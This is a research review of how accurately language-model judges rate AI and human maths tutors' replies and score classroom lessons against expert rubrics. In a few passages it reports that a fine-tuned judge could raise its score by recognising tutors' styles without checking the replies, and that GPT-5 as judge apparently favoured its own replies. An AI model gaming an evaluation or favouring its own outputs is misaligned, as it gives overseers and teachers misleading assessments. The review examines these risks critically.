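The best macro-F1 scores were 0.72 for mistake identification, 0.71 for actionability, 0.60 for mistake location and 0.58 for guidance. A system that always answered "Yes" would have scored between 0.22 and 0.28, so the winning systems had learned a good deal. The typical entry was much weaker. On guidance, the average submission labeled 56% of the replies to Bridge dialogues and 59% of those to MathDial dialogues correctly. Always answering "Yes" would have been correct for 53% of the whole test set.

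It's hard to tell how far the winners were from the best possible score. All six organisers labelled 83 of the replies, and their agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters). But they scored the systems with macro-F1, and didn't report the macro-F1 one organiser would have scored against the others. Some of the winners' errors are probably cases on which careful people would also disagree.

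The dialogue the systems had the most trouble with looks like one of those cases. Pat has 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies for a family of seven, and the question is how much each person will get if "each person gets the same number of each dessert". The student divides each dessert by seven to get 6, 9 and 3, then objects that these numbers aren't the same.

GPT-4 replied that 6, 9 and 3 is correct, and that the question didn't mean equal numbers of the three desserts. The organisers labelled this reply "No" on all four dimensions. The human expert replied that everyone just has to have a share and the answer should be 18. That reply received "To some extent" for identifying the mistake and "Yes" for locating it. Most of the systems' predictions for this dialogue were wrong according to these labels. But a teacher could reasonably give GPT-4 some credit for clearing up the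 wording, and wonder how much the student would learn from being told the answer is 18.

At the other extreme, every team correctly predicted that "That was a very good try!" doesn't tell the student what to do next. Every team also recognised three replies that explicitly pointed out the mistake.

The systems' accuracy depended on which tutor wrote the reply. Their predictions were wrong for 18% of Phi-3's replies and 20% of GPT-4's, but for 37% of the expert humans' and 42% of Llama-3.1-8B's. A judge that works well on one AI tutor may therefore work much less well on a human tutor or a different AI. Reply length may explain part of the difference, because a short reply leaves more for the judge to infer. In the original MRBench data, the experts' replies averaged 85 characters and GPT-4's averaged 198.

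Another risk is that a fine-tuned judge could improve its score by recognising tutors' styles. The same nine tutors appear in the training and test data, so the judge could learn that replies in GPT-4's style usually identify the mistake, without checking whether a particular reply does. Styles are clearly much easier to recognise than good guidance. In the fifth track, where systems had to identify which tutor wrote each reply, the best one reached a macro-F1 of 0.97, though it helped that no tutor appears twice in the same dialogue. The competition wasn't designed to detect judges relying on style, and replies from unfamiliar tutors would be a better test.

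### GPT-5 against a 2-billion-parameter model

In December 2025, *AITutor-EvalKit* tested three judges on the shared task's 1,547 test replies. GPT-5 and Prometheus 2 worked from prompts. LoMTL is a single 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 that the researchers fine-tuned on the shared task's training data to judge all four dimensions. LoMTL had an average accuracy of 0.72 and a macro-F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.66 and 0.58 for GPT-5 and 0.47 and 0.41 for Prometheus 2.

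The table gives accuracy first and macro-F1 second. The best shared-task figures in a row sometimes come from two different teams.

| Dimension | Always "Yes" | Best in shared task | LoMTL | GPT-5 | Prometheus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 0.74 / 0.28 | 0.88 / 0.72 | 0.86 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.58 / 0.48 |
| Mistake location | 0.58 / 0.25 | 0.77 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
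| Providing guidance | 0.53 / 0.23 | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.54 | 0.70 / 0.61 | 0.31 / 0.32 |
| Actionability | 0.49 / 0.22 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.43 |

GPT-5 had a higher macro-F1 than every team in the shared task on guidance, the dimension that needs the most interpretation. On mistake identification, which should be the easiest dimension, GPT-5 was less accurate than a judge that always answers "Yes". It must therefore have given a label other than "Yes" to many replies that the annotators thought had identified the mistake.

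One possible reason is that what counts as identifying a mistake depends on a convention. Suppose a student gets 6 × 9 + 2 wrong and the tutor only asks, "What is 6 times 9?" The question implies that something went wrong, but annotators have to decide whether that counts as identifying the mistake. A fine-tuned model can learn their decision from thousands of examples, while a prompted model has to infer it from a short definition. If this is right, clearer instructions would recover some of GPT-5's lost accuracy, and some of LoMTL's advantage comes from having learned the annotators' convention.

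Other large models may have similar strengths. *GRADE* (Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had macro-F1 scores of 0.68 for location and 0.67 for guidance, though on the development dialogues, not the test set.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, seems to be the newest general-purpose model anyone has tested against these labels. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and may well be better at judging whether a hint fits a student's error, but they would still have to guess the annotators' conventions.

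### The trouble with "To some extent"

The middle label, "To some extent", causes a large share of the errors. Every team in the shared task mislabelled the same four replies, and humans had labelled three of them "To some extent".

*AITutor-EvalKit* reports that LoMTL tends to overuse the label "Yes", especially on borderline replies. By a rough estimate from its figures and the shared task's label counts, LoMTL matched the human label on about 86% of the "Yes" replies, 59% of the "No" replies, and a little over a third of the "To some extent" replies. Someone using it to find bad tutoring would therefore miss about four in ten of the replies that humans labelled "No".

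The shared task also had a lenient score, which treats "Yes" and "To some extent" as the same label. On this measure the best macro-F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.92 for mistake identification and from 0.58 to 0.79 for guidance. Part of the rise is automatic, since choosing between two labels is easier than choosing between three. (Always answering "Yes" also rises, from 0.23 to 0.40 for guidance.)

Lenient scoring is particularly doubtful for guidance, where "To some extent" includes help that is partly or entirely wrong. It can therefore give full marks to a judge that approves of a hint containing wrong maths.

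More training data doesn't necessarily help. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the shared task's labels, then added 12,150 replies that Claude Opus 4.7 had written and labelled, deliberately mixing good, average and poor ones. Lenient accuracy on mistake identification rose from 85% to 96%, but the judge also mislabelled more of the "To some extent" replies as "Yes" (65%, up from 50%). The paper doesn't describe its test set, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table above.

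Al Hannan and colleagues then used this judge to compare commercial tutors. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with an average of 83%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last with 74%. The researchers report no human labels for these tutors' replies. Because the judge is so generous to borderline replies, the ranking might reflect which tutor gives the most half-good replies as much as which one teaches best.

### Tutors that the judges hadn't seen

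In June 2026, Petukhova and colleagues ran something closer to the missing test on unfamiliar tutors. They used GPT-5 and LoMTL to judge replies from several newer tutors. GPT-5 first removed replies with factual errors, and then both judges labelled the rest. The table shows the percentage of replies that each judge labelled "Yes". SocraticLM is a tutor trained to ask guiding questions, and TutorRL-7B is the reinforcement-learning tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues built. The last row is Petukhova and colleagues' own tutor.

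| Tutor | Mistake identified, GPT-5 | Mistake identified, LoMTL | Actionable, GPT-5 | Actionable, LoMTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94 | 85 | 76 | 20 |
| SocraticLM | 5 | 5 | 65 | 92 |
| TutorRL-7B | 28 | 81 | 88 | 92 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 57 | 82 | 62 | 92 |

These gaps are large. LoMTL's labels show TutorRL-7B pointing out the student's mistake nearly as often as GPT-5 does, but GPT-5's labels show TutorRL-7B usually failing to. GPT-5 was also too strict about mistake identification on the shared task's replies, so LoMTL's labels may be closer to what the original annotators would have given. This comparison has no human labels to confirm that.

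GPT-5's and LoMTL's ratings differ most on whether GPT-5's own replies are actionable. Petukhova and colleagues read some of the replies and found that GPT-5 often gave the full solution and the final answer, which leaves the student with little to do, so LoMTL seems to be right on this point. GPT-5 may favour its own replies, or it may fail to mark down worked solutions, whoever wrote them. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

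The researchers are more critical of the 92% actionability score LoMTL gives SocraticLM, because SocraticLM tends to ask general questions that have little to do with the student's mistake. But in MRBench's scheme, actionability only means that the student knows what to do next. Maurya and colleagues give "24 × 10 = ?" as an example of a reply that is actionable without being guidance. Under that definition LoMTL's score is defensible, and the mistake is treating high actionability as a sign that the whole reply is good.

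The four-dimension scheme also lacks a separate dimension for revealing the answer. MRBench had one, but the shared task dropped it, and *AITutor-EvalKit* and the later judges did the same. Al Hannan and colleagues reproduce an example in which the tutor tells a student that the next smallest digit in 3591 is 3. Human annotators labelled the reply "Yes" for identifying the mistake, locating it and giving guidance, and "No" only for actionability. A judge could therefore agree perfectly with the humans and still give three good marks out of four to a reply that reveals the answer, even though revealing answers seems to have harmed learning in Bastani and colleagues' experiment.

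Petukhova and colleagues also had ten people (master's and PhD students in language technology, and professors) compare pairs of replies. In 105 comparisons on 35 dialogues, they preferred the trained Qwen3-8B to GPT-5 54% of the time. LoMTL also usually scored the Qwen tutor higher, while GPT-5, when used as the judge, usually scored its own replies higher.

LoMTL's average kappa with the human choices was 0.52, and GPT-5's was 0.44. The humans' agreement with each other was 0.55 (Fleiss' kappa), so both judges were fairly close to that level. There were so few comparisons that the difference between the two judges could easily be luck.

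### Eight people who had tutored maths

None of these studies required its human raters to have taught. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) recruited four undergraduates and four PhD students who had tutored maths for an average of 35 months. Six of these tutors rated each of 40 replies to Bridge dialogues for usefulness, caring and sounding human, on a scale from 0 to 10. The judge was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which wrote out its reasoning before each score. The researchers averaged its scores over ten runs and compared them with the six tutors' average scores.

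| Quality | Spearman | Pearson | Reliability of the six-tutor average (two sets of replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.81 and 0.77 |
| Caring | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.81 and 0.78 |
| Usefulness | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.82 and 0.82 |
| Sounding human | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.64 and 0.58 |

These results are much better than those of MRBench's first judges. They are also uneven, and usefulness is the quality most directly connected with learning. The researchers defined it as encouraging students to recognise and correct their own mistakes rather than giving them the answer.

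Disagreement among the tutors doesn't explain the lower figure for usefulness. Their average usefulness rating had a reliability of 0.82, so a judge could in principle have reached a correlation of about 0.91 with it. For caring, the limit is about 0.89, and GPT-4o nearly reached it, with a Pearson correlation of 0.87.

GPT-4o compares better with a single tutor than with that limit. If the average of six tutors has a reliability of 0.82, a single tutor's is about 0.43, and that tutor's ratings would correlate at roughly 0.6 with the average of six others. The true correlation is probably slightly higher, because the reliability figure also counts differences in strictness between tutors as disagreement. GPT-4o's 0.62 for usefulness is therefore about what another experienced tutor might have achieved, and its 0.87 for caring is considerably higher than one tutor would achieve.

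The sample was only forty replies, so the 95% confidence interval for the Spearman correlation on usefulness is wide, from about 0.3 to 0.7. The sample also mixed replies from novices, expert teachers and GPT-4o with several kinds of advice, so part of the correlation may come from the judge telling these sources apart. The researchers used only dialogues in which the maths problem was clear from the last few messages, which excluded more than half of the conversations available for testing.

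Cho and colleagues used these scores to compare ways of advising tutors. They asked GPT-4o to infer expert teachers' methods from their conversations, then gave GPT-4o and human novices either this inferred advice or the experts' own account of their methods. The inferred advice produced better scores overall, but the clear improvement was in caring, and the differences in usefulness were not statistically significant. About 60% of the novices' replies with the inferred advice opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". GPT-4o can evidently recognise a kind opening about as well as any other judge, but it is less dependable on whether the rest of the reply helps the student find the mistake.

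## Can models score a classroom lesson?

Models have mostly done worse at scoring classroom lessons than at judging tutors' replies, though trained observers often disagree with each other about lessons too. A lesson runs to thousands of words, while a tutor's reply is a sentence or two about one mistake. An observer has to turn fifteen minutes of a lesson into a single number for something like "positive climate".

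Much of the evidence comes from maths lessons filmed by the NCTE project. It recorded 317 teachers, about five lessons each, with three cameras, a lapel microphone for the teacher and another microphone for the class. Hardy and Kim note that the project recruited the MQI raters for their expertise in maths teaching, and that both the MQI and the CLASS raters had to pass certification and keep recalibrating their scores.

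A model judging lessons from the NCTE transcripts has less evidence about the students than about the teacher. *The NCTE Transcripts* reports that the average transcript has 5,733 words, 88% of them spoken by the teacher. The transcribers marked something as inaudible in 21% of the students' turns but only 4% of the teacher's. This imbalance matters most for dimensions about the students' own reasoning.

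Still, a lesson's transcript contains information about its quality. Demszky and Hill trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to detect teaching moves such as building on a student's idea or asking students to explain their thinking. Lessons with more of these moves tended to have higher CLASS and MQI scores, even after allowing for differences between teachers and classes. So if a model's scores are unrelated to the experts' scores, the limits of the transcript can't be the only reason.

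### ChatGPT's first attempt

Wang and Demszky ran the first test of this kind in 2023. They had gpt-3.5-turbo score 100 segments, from transcripts with few inaudible passages, on three CLASS dimensions and four MQI dimensions. They used three prompts for each dimension, which gave 21 correlations with the expert scores. The two highest were 0.35 and 0.23, both for behaviour management, and the other 19 were between −0.11 and 0.17. Two unrelated sets of 100 scores would usually have a correlation within 0.2 of zero, so those 19 are no evidence that the model could judge those dimensions.

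The model usually gave the second-highest score, whatever happened in the lesson. Wang and Demszky concluded that its scores depended on the description of the dimension being rated and not on the transcript.

In some comments, the model misread the words it did have. When a student's turn was transcribed only as "[inaudible]", the model suggested that the student might feel ignored. In another lesson, the teacher said "We're doing something different now", asked everyone to look at the front, and asked a question about inches and yards. The model listed this as poor behaviour management, saying the teacher had changed the topic without any context, although the next few sentences supplied it.

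Two experienced maths teachers also reviewed 36 of the model's suggestions for getting students to reason more. In 82% of cases, the teacher in the transcript was already doing what the model suggested.

This result is dated because gpt-3.5-turbo was much weaker than current models. But later studies found a similar pattern, in which plausible scores often had little to do with the particular lesson.

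### Adding up single sentences

Later in 2023, *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs* took a different approach. Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch thought that a whole transcript was too much for a model to judge at once, so they had the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 judge one utterance at a time. For each utterance the model answered eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether "What animal roars?" promotes analysis and reasoning. A formula then turned the answers into an estimate of the CLASS score for Instructional Support:

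score = w · (g − m) / s + b

Here g is a list of eleven totals for the session, one for each question. Each total is the sum of the model's confidence in its "yes" answers to that question. The averages m and spreads s come from other sessions, and w and b are weights that the researchers fitted to human scores. They always tested the formula on teachers whose data they hadn't used to fit it.

The data came from 561 fifteen-minute sessions in pre-kindergarten classrooms and 172 with toddlers. The table shows correlations with the human scores for Instructional Support. "Word counts" means the counts of 300 common words and phrases, the number of question marks, and the total number of words.

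| Basis of the estimate | Pre-kindergarten | Toddlers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions only | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Word counts | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2's eleven answers | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Word counts and Llama 2 together | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| One human observer against the others | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The 0.48 is close to the human figure of 0.55, and the human observers had the advantage of watching the video. But the language model added very little, since word counts alone reached 0.47, and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did worse than the smaller one. The method was also fitted to human scores, which is different from asking a model to apply a rubric.

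Llama 2 was poor at judging individual utterances. The two researchers, who were trained in CLASS, independently labelled 100 utterances for whether they showed Instructional Support. Their labels correlated at 0.75 with each other, but Llama 2's scores correlated at only 0.35 with the average of their labels. Llama 2 once credited the single word "Yes" with all eleven good practices, apparently because it treated the word as the answer to its own question. Errors like this partly cancel out over a whole session, so the session score can be tolerable even when the feedback on individual sentences is not.

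Labeling sentences more accurately doesn't necessarily produce better lesson scores. In *Classroom Observation Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Wang, Hankour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to classify types of classroom talk, and it matched the human labels 79% of the time. But the type of sentence a teacher used is little help in judging whether it came at a good moment, and when the researchers used these types to predict Instructional Support, the correlation with the human scores was only 0.12.

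### GPT-5 in Hong Kong kindergartens

Fong and colleagues used GPT-5 to score classes of three- and four-year-olds on the full preschool version of CLASS. The sample was 87 observations, each 15 to 20 minutes long, from 38 classrooms in 30 kindergartens. They left out 83% of the available videos, mainly to get clear speech and a single teacher, so these transcripts were probably easier to follow than most.

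Eight people rated the videos. All had a degree or an early-childhood qualification, and a licensed CLASS trainer taught them the system. They practised on two sets of five videos, with feedback after each. At least two raters scored each observation, and the researchers averaged their scores.

The researchers used GPT-5 through the search service Perplexity in August 2025 and gave it a version of the same training. It received the CLASS manual and then did four rounds of practice. In each round, it received two transcripts with the human scores and notes, scored two more, and then received the human scores for those. The practice used 16 transcripts and left 71 for the test.

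The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers reversed the scale for negative climate, so a 7 there means no negativity.

| Dimension | Raters | GPT-5 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Emotional Support** | **5.49** | **4.69** | **0.41** |
| Positive climate | 5.44 | 4.28 | 0.44 |
| Negative climate (reversed) | 6.96 | 5.87 | 0.09 |
| Teacher sensitivity | 5.18 | 4.89 | 0.31 |
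| Regard for student perspectives | 4.39 | 3.69 | 0.30 |
| **Classroom Organization** | **5.12** | **5.13** | **0.12** |
| Behaviour management | 5.31 | 5.45 | 0.16 |
| Productivity | 5.34 | 5.30 | 0.03 |
| Instructional learning formats | 4.71 | 4.65 | 0.14 |
| **Instructional Support** | **2.94** | **3.22** | **0.20** |
| Concept development | 2.43 | 2.83 | 0.13 |
| Quality of feedback | 3.32 | 3.51 | 0.27 |
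| Language modelling | 3.07 | 3.32 | 0.14 |

Average scores can be misleading. On Classroom Organization, GPT-5's average was within 0.02 of the raters', but it was poor at identifying which sessions were well organised. On positive climate, it scored sessions more than a point too low on average, yet this was where it ranked them most accurately.

The low correlation for negative climate means little, because the raters gave 63 of the 71 sessions a perfect 7 and their scores barely varied. It is more worrying that GPT-5 gave a 7 to only six sessions. A teacher reading its scores would think that nearly every class had some hostility, when the raters who watched the videos saw none in most of them.

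With 71 sessions, these correlations are also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.19 to 0.58 for Emotional Support and −0.04 to 0.41 for Instructional Support, so it isn't certain that GPT-5 was better at judging Emotional Support.

### One kappa for ten dimensions

Fong and colleagues also report an overall weighted kappa of 0.681, which they say would meet the usual standard of reliability for CLASS. A kappa pooled over all ten dimensions could be that high despite the low correlations. They don't say whether they pooled the dimensions, but readers can check using the paper's other figures.

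Quadratic-weighted kappa can also be written as

κq = 2s₁₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + d²)

where s₁₂ is the covariance of the raters' and the model's scores, s₁² and s₂² are their variances, and d is the gap between their averages. For all 710 pairs of scores together, the published averages, spreads and correlations imply

κq ≈ 2 × 1.28 / (2.35 + 1.57 + 0.05) ≈ 0.65

which is close to 0.681. Calculated separately for each dimension, kappa would be somewhere between 0.01 and 0.29, with an average of about 0.16. (These are estimates, because they treat the paper's Spearman correlations as Pearson correlations and assume quadratic weights.) So the researchers almost certainly pooled the dimensions.

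About nine tenths of that covariance comes from differences between the dimensions. Negativity is rare in these kindergartens and concept development is weak, so one dimension nearly always scores high and the other low. GPT-5 had been given the human scores for 16 sessions and could have learned most of this pattern from them.

GPT-5's kappa of 0.681 is no evidence that it could tell a good session from a bad one. If it had ignored the transcripts and given every session its own average score on each of the ten dimensions, the same calculation would have produced a kappa of about 0.69. Using the raters' averages instead would have produced about 0.82.

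The human raters' kappas, from 0.67 to 0.86, may have the same problem. The paper doesn't report how well the raters agreed on each dimension, so it's hard to tell how much the 0.03 for productivity is due to GPT-5's errors rather than noise in the human scores.

Fong and colleagues recommend using such a model to screen classrooms or prompt teachers to reflect, but not to make high-stakes evaluations. Even screening seems optimistic for Classroom Organization, because the model would have to pick out the right classrooms.

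### Quality of feedback in maths lessons

The CLASS dimension "quality of feedback" measures how well a teacher's responses push students to keep thinking. Language models should be well suited to scoring it, because probing questions and hints are clear from the teacher's words. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, tested nine open models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Mixtral and Qwen3 families on 1,230 segments of the NCTE lessons. Each prompt included some scored examples.

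None of the models was as accurate as simply giving every segment the median score, which would have been off by 0.96 points on average. The best model, Mistral Small, was off by 1.02, and the worst, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, was off by 1.98. Size didn't help. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had a smaller error, at 1.63, and the smallest Qwen3 beat the largest.

A constant guess is hard to beat on this measure because experts gave 81% of the segments a 3, 4 or 5. A model could rank lessons quite well and still do worse than a constant guess if its scores were too high or too spread out. But Mistral Small doesn't seem to have ranked lessons well, since its published error and the spread of its scores imply a correlation of only about 0.1 with the experts' scores.

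Fine-tuning didn't produce much skill either. Bueno and colleagues trained eight small language models on 4,775 other segments, and the best of them, DeBERTa V3 large, only matched the constant guess, at 0.96. It did so by giving nearly every segment a score close to 4.

The researchers then tested whether the models' scores depended on the evidence they cited. Each model listed the ten sentences that mattered most for a segment's score. The researchers deleted these one at a time and had the same model rescore the segment. On a scale from 1 to 7, removing all ten lowered the score by an average of about 0.39 points for the largest Qwen3 model and 0.03 for Mistral Small.

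These changes are small, but they may understate the sentences' influence. Deleting an example of poor feedback should raise the score and deleting a good one should lower it, so the effects can cancel in the average. Fifteen minutes of talk may also contain a couple of hundred sentences, so deleting ten shouldn't change a sensible score much. Even so, if a teacher were given Mistral Small's list as an explanation of the score, the sentences on it would be ones that had almost no effect.

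*LLM-Human Alignment in Evaluating Teacher Questioning Practices* (Hou, Fütterer and colleagues, 2025) compared the evidence that models and a human rater selected from German maths lessons. The lessons came from Global Teaching Insights, an international video study of how teachers taught quadratic equations. Late-2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had to rate how demanding the teacher's questions were, from 1 to 4, and quote the passages that supported the rating. At best, 14% of the text selected by either the model or the rater was selected by both. Some of this gap does not count against the models, because the rater's highlights were working notes and the raters had not been told to mark everything relevant. The models and the rater did tend to agree on explicit questions.

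Gemini 2.5, from 2025, also fell short on the NCTE lessons. Across 38 MQI dimensions, no combination of prompt and model version agreed with the human raters as well as the raters agreed with each other. But Gemini correctly ranked teachers and lessons by overall quality, where errors on individual dimensions partly cancel out.

### Two tests of the World Bank's rubric

Teach is the World Bank's observation system for primary classrooms, mostly for use in poorer countries. Certified observers score about ten elements of a lesson, nearly all on a scale of 1 to 5. Two 2026 studies of Teach reached different conclusions.

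For *Validating AI-generated classroom observations* (2026), Melo, Recabarren and de la Maza at the Universidad de los Andes in Chile had eight LLMs score 12 classroom videos, ten times for each element of teaching. They compared the resulting 8,618 scores with scores that certified experts had agreed on. The LLMs' scores often changed from run to run, no model was reliable on every element, and agreement with the experts was "moderate at best". The models closest to the experts were often less consistent than the others.

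Twelve videos is a small sample. The ten runs show how much a model's scores vary on the same lesson, but they add no information about other lessons.

An earlier pilot from the same university, with almost the same title as *Validating AI-Generated Classroom Observations* (2026), used 20 recordings. It found moderate to strong correlations for time management and clear instruction, and weaker ones where the observer had to interpret relationships or emotions. This is nearly the reverse of the Hong Kong result, in which GPT-5 did best on Emotional Support and worst on Classroom Organization. The samples are too small to say whether models are generally good at one domain and bad at another.

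The more encouraging study comes from Peru. In *Reproducibility package for Scaling Up Classroom Observation With Large Language Models*, Lopez, Molina and colleagues (2026) gave the World Bank's certification exam to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To pass a segment, a trainee observer must be close enough to the reference scores on at least eight of ten elements, which means within one point for most elements. The best Gemini set-up passed 92.9% of simulated exams, a rate in the range of trained human observers. Its scores for individual elements were within one point of the human score 81% to 99% of the time.

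Krasnow, Lopez and colleagues' *Code and Data for "Scaling up classroom observation with large language models"* reports that the data were 199 transcripts of 15-minute audio segments, with 84 set aside for testing, and that the models produced their scores in April 2025. The simulation gave Gemini two attempts at each exam. If the attempts were independent, a 92.9% pass rate implies a pass rate of about 73% with a single attempt.

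Being within a point is also an easy standard on a five-point scale. A judge that always gives a 3 meets it for every lesson that deserves a 2, 3 or 4. Lopez and colleagues found that the two changes that helped most were giving the model a fuller rubric and telling it how scores are usually distributed. Knowing the usual distribution makes the model more likely to score within a point, but no better at telling two lessons apart. The exam still isn't trivial, because a set-up with a minimal rubric almost never passed.

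The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A model could easily be within a point of the expert score most of the time and still agree only moderately with experts on which lessons are better. The reference scores also differed, coming from a single certified observer in the Peruvian study and a consensus of experts in the Chilean one.

### What the transcript leaves out

In most of these studies, the observers watched a video and the model read a transcript. If a teacher quietens a table by walking over to it, the transcript may not show that. A transcript also doesn't show a smile, a sarcastic tone, what's on the board, or whether the children are listening.

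This probably explains some of the Hong Kong results. If faces and voices convey some of a classroom's warmth, a judge without access to them should underrate it, and GPT-5 scored positive climate more than a point lower than the raters did. Fong and colleagues give this explanation, though they also point out that people may overvalue warmth when they see it. The lack of information about movement and timing could explain the poor results on behaviour management and productivity.

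But missing information can't explain all the errors. Fong and colleagues had expected the best agreement on Instructional Support, because it depends most on language. The correlation was only 0.20, and GPT-5's scores were 0.4 points too high on concept development, which covers how teachers get children to reason. ChatGPT's criticism of the sudden change of topic and Llama 2's response to "Yes" were also mistakes about words the models had been given. Llama 2 also judged that "Write your own name on", a fragment of an instruction, could help children make connections, because writing your name develops a sense of identity.

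The cleanest way to separate the two problems is to have a person work from the transcript as well. Researchers tried this with lessons from Colombia and Switzerland, using one person who watched the video, another who read the transcript, and DistilBERT, a small fine-tuned language model. They measured how dependable each pair's combined scores were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.84 in Colombia and 0.90 in Switzerland for the model and the transcript reader, but only 0.23 and 0.59 for the model and the video watcher.

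So in those lessons, the source of evidence mattered more than whether the rater was human. The same may not be true of a prompted LLM, since this model had been trained for the task on text. But the result suggests that when a model working from text disagrees with an observer, researchers should do what few of them do and check whether a trained person reading the same text would have disagreed too.

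Adding video and audio to transcripts seems to help. Models trained on all three have scored lessons more accurately than human raters on 11 of the 18 dimensions in the Global Teaching Insights system. These specialised models learned from thousands of human scores, and some of their accuracy may come from learning which scores are common, as with the fine-tuned models for quality of feedback. In UW–Madison School of Education's *New research reveals whether AI can judge teaching as well as people*, researchers doing this kind of work call real classroom use "a distant goal" and note that the models learn from inconsistent human ratings.

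### Trained observers disagree too

*All that Glitters* (2024) warns that researchers often treat imperfect human labels as the truth, and that expert judgments in education are often unreliable. In the German lessons, fourteen trained raters scored how demanding the teachers' questions were. Each rater's average weighted kappa with the others was only 0.23.

In that study, GPT-4o agreed with a trained rater somewhat less than another trained rater would have. Its best kappa was 0.33, while the rater's kappa with colleagues on the same 28 segments was 0.48. The 0.48 is a fairer baseline than the lower human figure that makes GPT-4o look superior, because Hou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with only this rater, whom they had chosen for unusually detailed notes. The sample is too small to say how large the gap is.

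The preschool observers also disagreed a lot. One observer's score for quality of feedback correlated with the others' at only 0.35 in pre-kindergarten classrooms and 0.24 in toddler classrooms. On Instructional Support as a whole, the automatic estimates for toddler classrooms had a slightly higher correlation than the human scores, but this reflects the low agreement among observers more than the quality of the system. Just counting the teacher's questions did almost as well.

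If a single observer's reliability is 0.35, even a perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.6 with that observer. The NCTE data have just one expert rating for each CLASS dimension of each segment, so noise in the ratings must explain some of the poor results there. But it can't explain correlations near zero, such as ChatGPT's on positive climate or the 0.1 implied for Mistral Small, because a good judge would have done much better even against noisy scores.

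The remedy is to average scores from more observers per lesson. Raising reliability from 0.35 to 0.8 would take about eight observers. The pre-kindergarten sessions had an average of 1.67 observers, and the toddler sessions 1.30.

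## On what do models and teaching experts disagree, and why?

Low agreement with experts doesn't show what kind of mistake a model is making, or whether it is making one. The model may be lenient, or its scores may all follow from one general impression. Its preferences may be stronger than those of experts, or it may reward the wording of good teaching when the substance is missing. Its scores may also reflect a different but reasonable view of good teaching. These differences need different remedies. Subtracting a point from every score corrects simple leniency, but it won't correct a model that gives credit for any sentence ending in a question mark.

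### The same favourite, but not in the same conversations

In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people with teaching experience to compare human and AI tutors, without telling them that any of the tutors was an AI. The conversations covered 210 maths word problems. Those with human tutors came from MathDial. The AI tutor was MWPTutor, which runs GPT-4 within fixed rules that stop it from approving wrong answers. A language model played the student in every conversation, and participants saw only the first five messages of each.

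The researchers recruited 35 annotators through Prolific, a website that doesn't verify teaching experience. Five annotators compared each pair of conversations on engagement, empathy, conciseness and scaffolding, which means helping students reach an answer themselves. A vote for the AI tutor counted as +1, a vote for the human as −1 and a tie as 0, so each pair had a score between −5 and +5 on each quality. In December 2024, the researchers had GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-405B make the same comparisons. The models' combined scores ranged from −3 to +3.

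Dividing these scores by the number of voters makes them comparable. In the table, 0 means an even split and 1 means every vote went to the AI tutor.

| Quality | Educators' average vote | Models' average vote |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Engagement | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Empathy | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Scaffolding | 0.11 | 0.67 |

The educators and the models both preferred the AI tutor on all four qualities, although the educators' preference on engagement was small enough to be due to chance. But the educators' and models' scores for the same quality were only weakly correlated across the 210 pairs, so they agreed little on which conversations the tutor had handled better. The paper shows the correlations as a heat map, without numbers.

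The models' stronger preference for the AI tutor could be correct. If the AI tutor was slightly better in most conversations, a very careful judge would nearly always choose it, while people in a hurry would split their votes. But in that case, the models' preference should have been weakest in the conversations where the educators preferred the human, and the weak correlations give little evidence of that.

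However, the educators' votes were extremely noisy. The published agreement between them runs from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.11 for conciseness to 0.25 for empathy, but these figures are too high because of how the researchers handled ties. They counted each annotator as two people, who agree with each other except when the annotator chose a tie, so random voting would have produced a kappa of about 0.09 instead of 0. Estimated from the spread of the scores, agreement between different educators was roughly 0.01 for conciseness, 0.10 for scaffolding, 0.16 for engagement and 0.21 for empathy.

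Educators agreed so little about conciseness that, with five voting on each pair, even a judge that perfectly predicted the average educator's opinion would have a correlation of only about 0.25. The models' weak correlation for conciseness is therefore not evidence against them. Educators agreed more about engagement and empathy, where the same judge would reach about 0.7 and 0.75, and the models seem to have missed most of the opinions they shared.

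### One impression, several scores

Votes on the four qualities also tended to agree. This may be a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences scores that should be separate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence of it in human ratings from as early as 1920. The educators in the blind comparison seem to have shown it too, since one annotator's votes on different qualities agreed more than different annotators' votes on the same quality.

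GPT-4o preferred the AI tutor even on human-likeness and creativity. When Pal Chowdhury and colleagues asked it which tutor was more human-like, it chose the AI in 137 of the 210 pairs and the human in 26, whichever order the conversations came in. It also found the AI more creative in 118 pairs and the human in 23, although the prompt defined creativity only as physical things a teacher does in a classroom. Its written explanations showed that it often ignored this definition and relied on the everyday meaning of the word.

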